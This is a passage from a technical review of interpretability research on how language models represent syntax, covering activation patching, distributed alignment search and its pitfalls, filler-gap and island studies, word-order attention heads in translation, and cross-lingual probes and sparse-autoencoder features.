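The vectors *f* represent words, and the vectors *r* represent roles. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which ties a word to its role. *W* and *b* convert the sum into the model's vector space. Zhang and McCoy estimated *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* from the model's activations, then computed patches by changing only the subject term. The effects of these patches had a correlation of 0.9998 with those of real patches.

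This is good evidence that the change from one subject to another has a simple form in the residual stream. But the subject is always the second word in these prompts, so the evidence doesn't show whether that form represents the grammatical role of subject or just the second position.

### Learning which direction to patch

Patching a whole activation transfers everything that differs between two prompts. If grammatical information lies along a direction, researchers can transfer that part alone. For a direction *a* of length 1, a base vector $h_b$ and a patch vector $h_p$, the new vector is

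$$h'=h_b+(a\cdot h_p-a\cdot h_b)\,a.$$

In the invented vectors used earlier to explain erasure, "cat" was (3, 1), "cats" was (1, 3) and "foxes" was (3, 5), and the direction (1, −1) encoded grammatical number. Patching that direction from "foxes" into "cat" gives (1, 3), the vector for "cats", which changes the number without changing the animal.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the direction *a* from examples. Training keeps the language model frozen and adjusts *a* until the patch makes the model predict the word that fits the patch prompt. Unlike a probe, which learns to recognize a property in the model's vectors, DAS learns to change the model's output.

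Arora and colleagues used DAS to follow information through Pythia 1B in prompts such as "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", where "no" licenses "any". Information about the negation moved from "no" to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers, and to "landed" in later ones. Early in training, it went straight to the end of the prompt. The intermediate stops appeared in distinct stages between training steps 1,000 and 3,000. The finished model therefore does not seem to rely on a single head that attends from the last word back to "no".

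### Does one direction work for every kind of gap?

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, used DAS to test whether models handle different gaps in the same way. They trained directions in the residual stream of Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. A direction trained on six of the seven constructions could be tested on the seventh. If patching it made the model expect a gap there too, the constructions would share some structure inside the model.

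The directions transferred much better to new constructions than to two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other tested whether a direction merely makes the model predict a period, by contrasting verbs like "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs like "liked", which need an object. We can learn little from this second control about earlier positions in the sentence, because its two prompts differ in a relevant way only at the verb.

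Transfer was stronger when both sets of sentences asked about people ("who") or both about things ("what"), although this difference shouldn't affect the structure. Directions trained on common constructions, such as embedded questions, tended to work on other constructions, and rare constructions, such as pseudo-clefts, benefited from directions trained on others. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models develop robust mechanisms for constructions they encounter often and reuse those mechanisms for similar, rarer ones.

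Directions trained on a single clause worked less well in sentences with two, such as "I know who the man said that the boy liked". They still worked up to "man", before any sign of a second clause. Their effect dropped at "said" and recovered gradually, becoming clear again at "liked". A fully abstract mechanism should work equally well in both clauses.

A shared direction in the residual stream doesn't show that the same heads wrote it, since different heads can produce similar vectors. The three heads found by patching in Pythia 1B are better evidence for a shared mechanism at the level of attention heads.

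### When a gap is not allowed

Some phrases, which linguists call islands, block the link between a filler and a gap. "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, although its meaning is clear. But most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", even though it also joins two verb phrases with "and".

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, tested whether models make the same distinctions. They used 33 pairs of joined verb phrases that people had rated for acceptability, and 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For each pair of phrases, they compared the surprisal *S* of an object and of a period after "what" and after "that":

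$$\big[S(\text{it}\mid\text{what})-S(\text{it}\mid\text{that})\big]-\big[S(\text{.}\mid\text{what})-S(\text{.}\mid\text{that})\big]$$

For example, if the surprisals were 8 and 3 for "it" and 2 and 6 for the period, the score would be 5 − (−4) = 9. A high score means "what" makes the model expect a gap. The correlation between these scores and the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across the models.

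The researchers then trained DAS on ordinary questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied the directions it found to the joined phrases in three small models. The directions had larger effects on phrases with higher scores. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the models use their ordinary gap mechanism in all these sentences, but that islands partly block it.

The transfer to acceptable phrases supports a common mechanism. The correlation is weaker evidence for blocking, because the score is itself a log-odds ratio, equal to the effect of replacing the base prompt's entire computation with the patch prompt's. If, for any reason, "what" barely changes a model's prediction after "hates art and loves", even a complete patch will have little effect.

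To find what does the blocking, they trained new directions to turn unacceptable phrases into acceptable ones. They expected the effect to appear mainly at the second verb, but it began at the first. Vocabulary may explain this, since acceptable phrases tend to start with verbs that take no object, such as "looked down", and unacceptable ones with a verb and object, such as "baked cookies". A simple classifier given only context-free word vectors for the first verb phrase correctly sorted all 16 training phrases.

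Boguraev and Mahowald also took GPT-2's representation of "and" in 100,000 short passages from books and measured where each one fell along one of these directions. Passages like "men look up and see" were near the acceptable end, and passages like "meat and bread" were near the other end. They propose that GPT-2 represents two senses of "and", one that links the stages of an event and one that lists things. But GPT-2 can't attend to later words when it processes "and", so the direction might only separate "and" after a noun from "and" after a verb or adverb. They say they can't rule out such surface cues.

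### How far can a learned direction mislead?

DAS can find a direction that changes the output even where the model has no relevant mechanism. Arora and colleagues showed this by replacing the correct answers with arbitrary words, so the direction had to make the model output "dog" for one kind of prompt and "give" for the other. On the real tasks in Pythia 1B, DAS had an average effect of 10.74, against 3.66 for directions taken from linear probes. After they subtracted the effects on the arbitrary task, DAS scored 3.34 and the probes 4.24, a rise for the probes because their effects on the arbitrary task were sometimes negative. DAS even found effects in a model before it had been trained.

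The study that identified the three heads also tested DAS on filler-gap sentences with new vocabulary and new templates. The learned directions worked much less well on these sentences than on new sentences made from the training vocabulary. Ordinary activation patching, which needs no training, gave consistent results on both sets of sentences. The DAS results were closer to those of ordinary patching when the researchers applied DAS to the outputs of individual heads. Transfer from one construction to another therefore doesn't rule out overfitting if the sentences share much of their vocabulary.

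A direction that works on new sentences can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies a number *x* from input to output. Its three internal units hold *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect. Because the second unit is normally 0, the output normally comes from the third alone.

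Suppose the base input is 1 and the patch input is 5, so the units hold (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input, even though the direction doesn't involve the third unit. The direction combines the first unit, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which can affect the output but is normally always 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

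They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model should answer "Mary". They measured how much a patch reduces the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappears. Patching all the activations of a feed-forward network in the middle of the model gave −8%, meaning the preference grew slightly. Patching only a single direction that DAS found in those activations gave 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that can't affect the network's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

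Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They show that even the third unit of the small network, which clearly carries the input, fails the same test. When they remove the part of that unit's direction that has no effect on the output, patching moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They also note that the 46.7% direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that such a direction still matters, because several components may each contribute part of the signal.

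The test can reject a direction the model uses, as Wu and colleagues point out. But the gap between −8% and 46.7% is still a warning sign, because a direction shouldn't transfer far more information than the activations that contain it. In the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely, the two results were much closer, at 123.6% for the whole vector and 140.7% for the learned direction.

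The 2025 filler-gap study trained its directions in the residual stream, so this problem is less of a concern there than overfitting. The island study also trained directions inside feed-forward networks, where the risk is greater. Neither problem affects the evidence for heads 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2, because it comes from replacing the heads' whole outputs, not from a learned direction.

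## Do particular attention heads set the word order in translation?

The heads that link a filler to its gap in Pythia 1B work within English, which has one set of word order rules, but translation involves a second set. To translate "I saw the green car" into Dutch, a model has to write the adjective after the article ("de groene auto"), but in French it has to write the noun ("la voiture verte"). The two translations have the same meaning but different word orders, so any part of the model that sets the order should behave differently between them.

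*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes a search for attention heads that set word order in three open models. The researchers conclude that certain heads encode the target language's word order independently of which language it is. Their experiments support a weaker claim, that a few heads slightly influence whether the next word is, for example, a noun or an adjective.

### Reading a model's guesses before the last layer

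One of the study's tools is the logit lens. A language model normally makes a prediction only after its last layer, by comparing the residual stream with an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison after an earlier layer ℓ:

$$P_\ell(t)=\frac{e^{u_t\cdot h_\ell}}{\sum_v e^{u_v\cdot h_\ell}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and $u_t$ is the output vector of token *t*. The result is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

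Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the lens to Llama 2, a family of models trained on about 90% English text. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then the French word "fleur" ("flower"). In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed no sensible guess in the first 40. The guesses were then mostly English words such as "flower" until layer 70, and mostly Chinese only in the last ten layers.

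Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent a concept, and that its vector lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model saw so much English in training. They prefer this explanation to the one the result seems to suggest, that the model translates into English first. Much of the vector points in directions mostly unrelated to any token's output vector. The lens can't detect what the model stores in those directions, which may include the target language.

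Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, went on to test such representations with activation patching. In one experiment on Llama 2 7B, the base prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese, and the patch prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian. The researchers patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time:

- Up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
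- From layer 12 to about layer 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- In later layers, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

After a patch, later layers can still copy information from the earlier tokens of the base prompt. At layer 12, the patched vector already encodes Italian as the output language but does not yet encode the concept "book", so the model uses "lemon" from the base prompt and outputs the Italian word for it. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the output language reaches the last token before the content does. This sequence may depend on the task, since they mention a study of factual recall that found the opposite.

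### Eight possible next words

Translating single words involves no word order, so the 2026 study used short sentences. Its three datasets each contrast two orders:

| Dataset | Sentences | One order | The other order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | 197 | Adjective first: Chinese, Dutch, English, German, Russian | Noun first: French, Italian, Vietnamese | "the heavy bag", French "le sac lourd" |
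| Subject, verb and object | 154 | Verb before object: Chinese, English, Russian | Object before verb: Japanese, Turkish | "the woman closes the window", Turkish "kadın pencereyi kapatır" |
| Modal verb | 31 | Modal first: Chinese, English, German | Modal last: Turkish | "the teacher has to sleep", Turkish "öğretmen uyumak zorunda" |

The researchers wrote or generated the sentences in English, translated them with DeepL and checked the word order by hand. For French, they chose adjectives that normally follow the noun. They tested three models: mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on a balanced mix of languages; Llama 3 8B, which was trained mostly on English; and Aya Expanse 8B, whose developers haven't disclosed the mix of its training languages.

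Each prompt contains one complete translation as an example, then a new sentence and the beginning of its translation. In one pair, the base prompt gives "I saw the green car" and the French words "J'ai vu la". The patch prompt gives "I saw the red chair" and the Dutch words "Ik zag de". The base prompt should continue with "voiture verte" and the patch prompt with "rode stoel", so the two differ in order, language and content. Combining these differences in every possible way gives eight next words:

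| Next word | Order | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| voiture ("car") | base | base | base |
| verte ("green") | patch | base | base |
| chaise ("chair") | base | base | patch |
| rouge ("red") | patch | base | patch |
| auto ("car") | base | patch | base |
| groene ("green") | patch | patch | base |
| stoel ("chair") | base | patch | patch |
| rode ("red") | patch | patch | patch |

If patching a layer makes "verte" the most likely next word, the patch has changed the prediction from a noun to an adjective without changing the language or the content. The study treats this as a change of word order.

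### English words in French order

Before patching, the researchers used the logit lens to follow ordinary translations through the layers. When Llama 3 translated "Ich sah den roten Apfel" ("I saw the red apple") from German into French, its middle layers gave the English word "apple" a higher probability than "red". When it translated from French into German, they gave "red" the higher probability. These intermediate predictions were in English but followed the word order of the target language.

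If the model first composed an English phrase and then converted it into French, "red" should come first in both cases. This result is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't compose the whole phrase in English first. Aya Expanse behaved similarly. In mGPT, the lens showed no English words in the middle layers. This fits Wendler and colleagues' explanation, because English didn't dominate mGPT's training text.

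The lens shows that by the middle layers, the model favors the concept that comes next in the target language. The researchers infer that these models determine the target language's syntax before choosing its words. But the lens would show the same thing if the model had only picked out "Apfel" as the next word to translate, without representing a general order of nouns and adjectives.

### Does order switch before language?

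With the French and Dutch prompts in Llama 3, patching early layers left "voiture" (French for "car") as the most likely next word. From layer 14 it was "verte" (French for "green"), from layer 17 "groene" (Dutch for "green"), and from layer 19 "rode" (Dutch for "red"). So the word order switched first, then the language, and finally the content.

The researchers then averaged over many combinations of languages. For each kind of word, they recorded the largest increase in probability that patching any layer produced, and the layer that produced it:

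| Dataset and model | Order only ("verte") | Order and language ("groene") | All three ("rode") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun, mGPT | 0.02 (layer 7) | 0.12 (12) | 0.23 (19) |
| Adjective and noun, Aya Expanse | 0.10 (11) | 0.52 (19) | 0.65 (31) |
| Adjective and noun, Llama 3 | 0.09 (14) | 0.21 (16) | 0.55 (25) |
| Verb and object, mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.04 (12) | 0.09 (19) |
| Verb and object, Aya Expanse | 0.07 (15) | 0.27 (16) | 0.41 (29) |
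| Verb and object, Llama 3 | 0.08 (14) | 0.11 (14) | 0.31 (27) |
| Modal verb, mGPT | 0.00 (7) | 0.07 (12) | 0.35 (23) |
| Modal verb, Aya Expanse | 0.06 (18) | 0.37 (19) | 0.63 (29) |
| Modal verb, Llama 3 | 0.05 (15) | 0.19 (16) | 0.57 (31) |

In eight of the nine rows, order peaks first, then language, then content. The exception is Llama 3 on verbs and objects, where order and language peak together at layer 14. But the order-only effect is never more than 0.10, and in two of mGPT's rows it rounds to zero. The peak layer of an effect that rounds to zero doesn't show when a model sets the order, so those two rows provide almost no evidence for the sequence.

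Comparing the peaks is also problematic, because "verte" would peak before "groene" even if order and language switched at the same time, as long as they switched gradually. Suppose that after some layer, the patch has a 50% chance of switching the order and an independent 50% chance of switching the language. Leaving content aside, "voiture", "verte", "auto" and "groene" each have a probability of 0.25. A few layers later, when both switches are complete, "groene" has a probability of 1 and "verte" has fallen to zero.

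If word order switches before language, "verte", where only the order has changed, should become much more likely than "auto", where only the language has changed. The study's table of averages leaves out words like "auto", so it doesn't allow this comparison. The Llama 3 example is better evidence than the averages because "verte" became the most likely word of all. If order and language switched at the same time, "verte" would at best tie with the other words.

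The same French and Dutch prompts gave a less clear result in Aya Expanse, where word order and language switched together at layer 15 and "verte" never became more likely than the alternatives. The researchers acknowledge that word order and language may be more closely tied in this model.

### Effects in one direction only

Averaging also hides large differences between directions. In the modal verb dataset, when the patch language was Turkish, which puts the modal last, the order-only effect was 0.12 in Aya Expanse and 0.10 in Llama 3. When Turkish was the base language, the effect was 0.00 in both models. If the models set word order in a separate stage, the effect should appear in both directions. The base language may partly explain why it doesn't, since a Turkish sentence rarely continues "öğretmen" ("teacher") directly with "zorunda" ("has to"), and the patch may be too weak to make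 the model produce such an unlikely word.

For adjectives and nouns, the study's list of language combinations includes only base languages that put the noun first, the reverse of what is written in its text. The averages therefore don't show what happens when a noun-first prompt supplies the patch. The researchers examined one such case by combining patching with the logit lens. When they patched layer 14 of Llama 3 from a French translation into a German one, the English noun became much more prominent in later layers, and the German noun began to compete with the German adjective. A word-order signal from French should have this effect, but this result comes from a single pair of languages.

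The researchers also ran a small test on natural text, using the English, German and French versions of 27 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of parallel translations. The results were less encouraging for Llama 3, where order and language again peaked together at layer 14, with effects of only 0.04 and 0.01. Aya Expanse kept the expected sequence, with an order-only effect of 0.09. The researchers say the dataset is too small for firm conclusions.

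### Finding the heads

To find out which heads are responsible, the researchers chose one layer in each model where the order seemed to switch and patched its heads one at a time, using the adjective and noun sentences. For a head *h* and a next word *t*, they calculated the ratio

$$R(h,t)=\frac{P(t\mid\text{patch }h)}{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h'\in H}P(t\mid\text{patch }h')},$$

where *H* is the set of all heads in that layer. A ratio of 3 means that patching this head makes the word three times as likely as patching an average head in the layer does. A head that sets the order should have ratios above 1 for all the words in the patch prompt's order, here "verte", "rouge", "groene" and "rode".

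One head stood out in Llama 3 (14.25, or head 25 in layer 14) and one in Aya Expanse (15.0), with ratios of up to 3 to 5. Both also slightly favored words in the patch language. In mGPT, the effect was spread over several heads. The strongest were 11.2, with a ratio of about 1.44, and 11.7, with about 1.27. Head 11.2 also affected the language, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect on word order from its effect on language.

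As with the log-odds measure, a patch can produce a high ratio without changing which word the model predicts, because a word that becomes four times as likely may still be unlikely.

The choice of layers is a bigger concern. The researchers searched layer 15 of Aya Expanse and layer 11 of mGPT, but in their averages for adjectives and nouns, the order-only effect peaks at layer 11 in Aya Expanse and layer 7 in mGPT. The searched layer matches the peak only in Llama 3. Heads 15.0 and 11.2 are the strongest in the layers searched, but other layers may contain stronger ones. Patching every head in every layer would show whether they do, and how unusual a ratio of 3 is.

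### Swapping in the average of another language

If a head sets word order regardless of language, its output should be interchangeable between languages with the same order. To test this, the researchers averaged the output of each model's most order-sensitive head over all translations into one language, then replaced the head's output in a translation into another language with this average. For a translation into French, an average from Vietnamese should change little because both languages put the noun first. An average from German, which puts the adjective first, should make an adjective more likely without making German words more likely.

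They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares a distribution *P* with a distribution *Q*:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change. If the probability of a noun rather than an adjective falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04.

The divergence between nouns and adjectives was consistently higher when the two languages had different orders. The researchers call the effect small, as one would expect from replacing a single head. The balance between words of the two languages barely changed. Because averaging removes the content of individual sentences, the effect can't come from any particular noun or adjective. How closely the languages are related doesn't easily explain it either, because Vietnamese is unrelated to French and Italian.

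This is the study's best evidence for heads that respond to order rather than language. But the divergence is positive whichever way the probabilities move, so by itself it doesn't show that they moved toward the patched order. The pattern was clearest in mGPT and Llama 3, and weaker and less symmetric in Aya Expanse. The clear result in mGPT is odd, since its strongest head had also affected the language in the earlier test.

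German was an exception, because averages from noun-first languages had no clear effect on translations into it in Aya Expanse or Llama 3. The closely related Dutch showed the usual pattern, so German's similarity to English can't be the whole explanation. When the source language was German, English was also an exception, both as the base language and as the patch language. The researchers speculate that English has a more neutral status inside these models.

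Another possibility is that English is the default output. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found that removing the heads that select the target language left Gemma 3 12B unable to write consistently in other languages, but it still produced English when translating into English. If English word order is also a default, replacing one head might not disturb it. That could explain why English is an exception as a base language, but not why German is.

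### No shared pattern in the heads' outputs

If an order-sensitive head wrote one signal for "noun first" and another for "adjective first", its average outputs for French, Italian and Vietnamese, which usually put the noun first, should resemble each other. The researchers compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They found no clustering by word order.

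Lasnier and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 12B, the outputs of the head with the most influence on the target language clustered by that language. Outputs were similar for translations into the same language, but for different target languages the similarity was mostly as low as in a comparison with unrelated web text, with exceptions such as Spanish and Portuguese. So the similarity between a head's outputs can indicate what the head does.

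The researchers conclude that the order heads share a function but not a geometry. However, cosine similarity compares whole vectors, so it can miss a small shared component. Suppose each language's average vector has a part of length 5 that is perpendicular to every other language's, plus a part of length 1 that points one way for noun-first languages and the opposite way for adjective-first ones. The cosine between two languages is then 1/26, or about 0.04, if they have the same order and −0.04 if they don't. That difference would be hard to see, but the length-1 part could still influence the next word.

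A more sensitive test would estimate the direction that separates French and Italian from Dutch and German, then check whether it also separates Vietnamese from Chinese. If patching along that direction alone changed the word order in Vietnamese and Chinese, the heads would share a signal after all.

### A rule of order or just the next word?

In every sentence in the study, the word order determines the part of speech of the next word. After "J'ai vu la", for example, the next word in French order is always a noun. A head that only signals "a noun comes next" would therefore pass every test described so far, including the one with averages, because the next word is a noun in all the French, Italian and Vietnamese translations that are averaged.

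French adjectives could help test whether a head carries a general word-order rule or information about the next word, because some come before the noun, as in "la petite voiture" ("the little car"). Researchers could copy the head's output at "la" in that phrase into a sentence that continues with "voiture verte" ("green car"). Both sentences are French, so a signal meaning "French puts the noun first" should be the same in both. If "verte" becomes more likely, the head carries information about the next word.

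Researchers could also patch one word later, where French needs the adjective after "J'ai vu la voiture" and Dutch needs the noun after "Ik zag de groene". There, a head that represents the noun-first rule should promote an adjective, which would distinguish it from a head that simply signals "noun".

Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, patched activations from English multiple-choice questions into the same questions in other languages to see whether this corrected wrong answers. As a control, they patched from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. If both patches worked equally well, the activations might carry only the letter. A similar control for word order would patch from a sentence such as "La voiture est" ("The car is"), which can continue with "verte" for reasons unrelated to the order of adjectives and nouns. If this patch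 worked as well as one from Dutch, the Dutch patch need not have transferred a word-order rule.

### Copying the order of the example

Another difficulty is that each prompt includes a complete translation from the same dataset. A French prompt might contain "j'ai vu le sac lourd", in which a noun follows the article. A head could copy this pattern without using anything the model learned about French in training.

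Copying would also explain how the model could determine word order before language, because a head that copies the order from the example doesn't need to identify the language. A model that applies a language's rule must have identified the language in some form, since the order in these datasets depends entirely on the target language. But it could do so from the label "Français" before its vector at the last token favors French words.

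Models tend to repeat sentence structures, an effect called structural priming. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) reports this effect in all its tests within one language and most of its tests across languages, and presents it as evidence for shared grammar. Even a head that copies from the example might therefore represent structure, but the copying wouldn't show that the head supplies the target language's rule.

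Lasnier and colleagues found how much such heads can depend on examples. When they gave the model none, patching had little effect on any head, whereas one example was enough to identify the important ones. Their prompts didn't name the languages, so without an example the model had no way to tell what was wanted. The word-order prompts do name them, which makes several tests possible:

- Remove the example and see whether head 14.25 still affects the order.
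- Use an example without an adjective, such as "I saw the bag", so that it gives no clue to the adjective's position.
- Put the French example in the wrong order ("le lourd sac") and see whether the head's output follows the example or the language label.

### Pointing to the word to translate next

A head could also influence word order by selecting which source word to translate next. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found that every model they examined had heads that match source words to their translations. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect.

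*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model. As the model translates, the head attends to the earlier words that correspond to what comes next. Its attention jumps back and forth because the languages order their words differently. Once the model has translated "the" in "I saw the green car", a head like this would attend to "car" for French and "green" for Dutch. It would help produce the right order, but the word-order rule would come from whatever directs its attention.

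The location of the word-order heads makes this explanation plausible. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that the heads that most help a model prefer a correct translation to a mismatched one are in layers 13 and 14 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 15 to 20 of Aya 23 8B. The word-order study used closely related models and found its heads in layers 14 and 15. Much of the information needed for translation seems to reach the last token in these layers, so a head there might affect the choice between "voiture" and "verte" by bringing in the noun or the adjective.

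The attention patterns of heads 14.25 and 15.0 would help distinguish these explanations. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that attend mainly to source words, others that attend to language names and punctuation, and others that attend to neighboring tokens. Attention to "car" or "green" would suggest pointing, attention to the example would suggest copying, and attention to the label "Français" would fit a rule for French.

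### Removing the heads

The word-order study shows that replacing a head's output can shift the probabilities, but not that the model needs the head to get the order right. In a stricter test, Brinton and colleagues replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads for each target language with averages and had the model translate again. Translation quality fell about twice as much as when they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The model also became worse at telling right from wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, so the heads weren't specific to translation.

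If head 14.25 sets the word order, removing it should produce the right French words in the wrong order, such as "la verte voiture". Wrong words, or words in another language, would suggest that the head carries content or language instead. If nothing changed, the head might be unnecessary, or other heads might be compensating.

In the opposite intervention, Lasnier and colleagues added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads for language and 1% of those for meaning to a prompt that contained only the sentence to translate. Gemma 3 12B then translated about as well as with explicit instructions. To test word order, researchers could add head 14.25's average output from French translations while the model translates into Dutch, and let the model write the whole phrase. If the head carries a noun-first order, the model should tend to write "de auto groene" instead of "de groene auto".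 If the head signals only that a noun comes next, the model might write "de auto" and leave out the color.

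## Do languages with different word orders share the same syntactic components?

The heads described in *Separating Syntax from Language* seem to respond similarly to languages that share a word order. Languages with different orders could share components too, but that depends partly on what each language uses word order for. English uses it to show who did what to whom. Russian and Turkish mostly use case endings for this, which mark a noun's role wherever it appears in the sentence, and German uses both.

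| Language | Sentence | Word for word | With the nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The dog bit the boy | – | The boy bit the dog (new meaning) |
| Russian | Sobaka ukusila malchika | dog bit boy-OBJECT | Malchika ukusila sobaka (same meaning) |
| Turkish | Köpek çocuğu ısırdı | dog child-OBJECT bit | Çocuğu köpek ısırdı (same meaning) |
| German | Der Hund biss den Jungen | the-SUBJECT dog bit the-OBJECT boy | Den Jungen biss der Hund (same meaning) |

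German articles don't always show which noun is the subject. "Die" is the same for feminine subjects and objects, so in "Die Katze biss die Frau" ("The cat bit the woman") readers have to rely on word order.

In a left-to-right model, word order also determines which words can attend to which. In "The cat chases the mouse", the object can attend to the verb but the verb can't attend to the object. The reverse is true in the Japanese version, "neko ga nezumi o oikakeru" (cat SUBJECT mouse OBJECT chases). A head that attends from verbs to their objects would therefore work in Japanese but not in English. The two languages could still share later representations, such as a direction in the residual stream that marks a noun as an object. Bidirectional models like BERT don't have this constraint, so it is easier to look for shared components in them.

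### Trees that transfer between languages

Ravishankar and colleagues found one head in multilingual BERT that tracks subjects in both Hindi and English. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) asked whether the same model also encodes whole syntax trees in a form shared across languages. They trained structural probes in 11 languages and tested them on languages absent from their training data. If a probe trained on French recovers Spanish trees, the directions it reads must carry similar information in both languages.

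The table shows UUAS for five of the languages. The baseline is the higher of two scores, one from a chain of neighboring words and the other from a probe on a model with random attention layers. The last column shows what share of the gain over that baseline remains when the probe trains only on the other ten languages.

| Language | Usual place of the verb | Baseline | Probe trained on this language | Probe trained on the other ten | Gain kept |
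|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Often first | 57.1 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 85% |
| Spanish | Before the object | 55.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 83% |
| Farsi | Last | 52.6 | 70.7 | 63.3 | 59% |
| English | Before the object | 57.4 | 80.1 | 68.9 | 51% |
| Chinese | Before the object | 44.2 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 32% |

Across all 11 languages, about 70% of the gain remained. Verb position explains little of the variation between languages, since English and Chinese have the same basic order as Spanish but keep much less of the gain. This is a weak test, though, because Farsi is the only one of the 11 that regularly puts the verb last.

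Probes trained on a single language sometimes failed to transfer to another. In English, a probe trained on Arabic found 47.2% of the links and one trained on Chinese found 50.5%, both below the random baseline of 57.4%.

Chi and colleagues tested adjectives separately, using French because it has both orders. A probe trained on English, where 99% of adjectives precede the noun, found 90.6% of the French links with the adjective first and 89.8% of those with the noun first. Averaged over the languages of each type, accuracy on the unfamiliar order was within 2 points of accuracy on the familiar one. These similar scores could mean that the representation ignores order, but they could also come from a probe that favors neighboring words, since French adjectives usually stand right beside their noun and the probe's distances have no direction. The study reports no neighbor-rule score for these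 links.

The vectors do reflect word order in another way. Chi and colleagues took the difference between the mapped vectors of each word and its governor, then plotted 100,000 of these differences in two dimensions. Links of the same type from different languages tended to cluster together, although the probe had no information about types. But adjectives formed two clusters, one for those before the noun, as in Chinese, and another for those after it, as in French. Phrases such as "in the park" appeared near subjects if they came early in the sentence and near objects otherwise. So multilingual BERT may group some links by position as well as by grammatical role. However, the plotting method can exaggerate clusters, and a simpler projection showed no clear trend.

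### Shared features for number, gender and tense

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for sharing in two left-to-right models. Llama 3 8B trained mostly on English, while Aya 23 8B's developers built it for 23 languages. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of directions, called features, and approximates each residual stream vector *x* as a sum of a few of them:

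$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i(x)$ is how active it is, and *b* is a constant vector. Most of the $f_i(x)$ are zero. One feature might be active on plural nouns and another on past-tense verbs.

To find the features that matter for a concept, Brinkmann and colleagues trained probes to detect it, then used attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of a patch without running the model again for every feature:

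$$\text{effect}\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\,\big(f_i^{\text{patch}}-f_i^{\text{base}}\big),$$

where *m* is the output of interest, here the probe's score. If the score rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, and patching would lower the activation from 4 to 0, the estimated effect is −2. The researchers averaged the slope over several points between the two values, which makes the estimate more accurate.

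For each concept and language, the researchers kept the 32 features with the largest effects. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy in Llama 3 to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the quarter shared by the most languages cut it to 64%.

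To test the model itself rather than the probes, the researchers chose one feature per concept and set it to an artificial value while Llama 3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the translation as intended, for example from present to past tense, and rarely changed other concepts. But one feature wasn't enough for some concepts. The researchers also had to tune the values for each concept and language, and some interventions produced nonsense.

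The shared features therefore have some influence on output, but they provide little evidence about word order. The probes received the sum of the vectors for all the words in a sentence, which doesn't record where a feature was active. The method may also overstate how much the languages share, because the autoencoders learned their features mostly from English text. In English, the Llama 3 autoencoder preserved 93% of the benefit of using the model's real vectors instead of zeros, but in Chinese it preserved only 81%. It may have missed features that matter only in Chinese.

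### Where the circuits part ways

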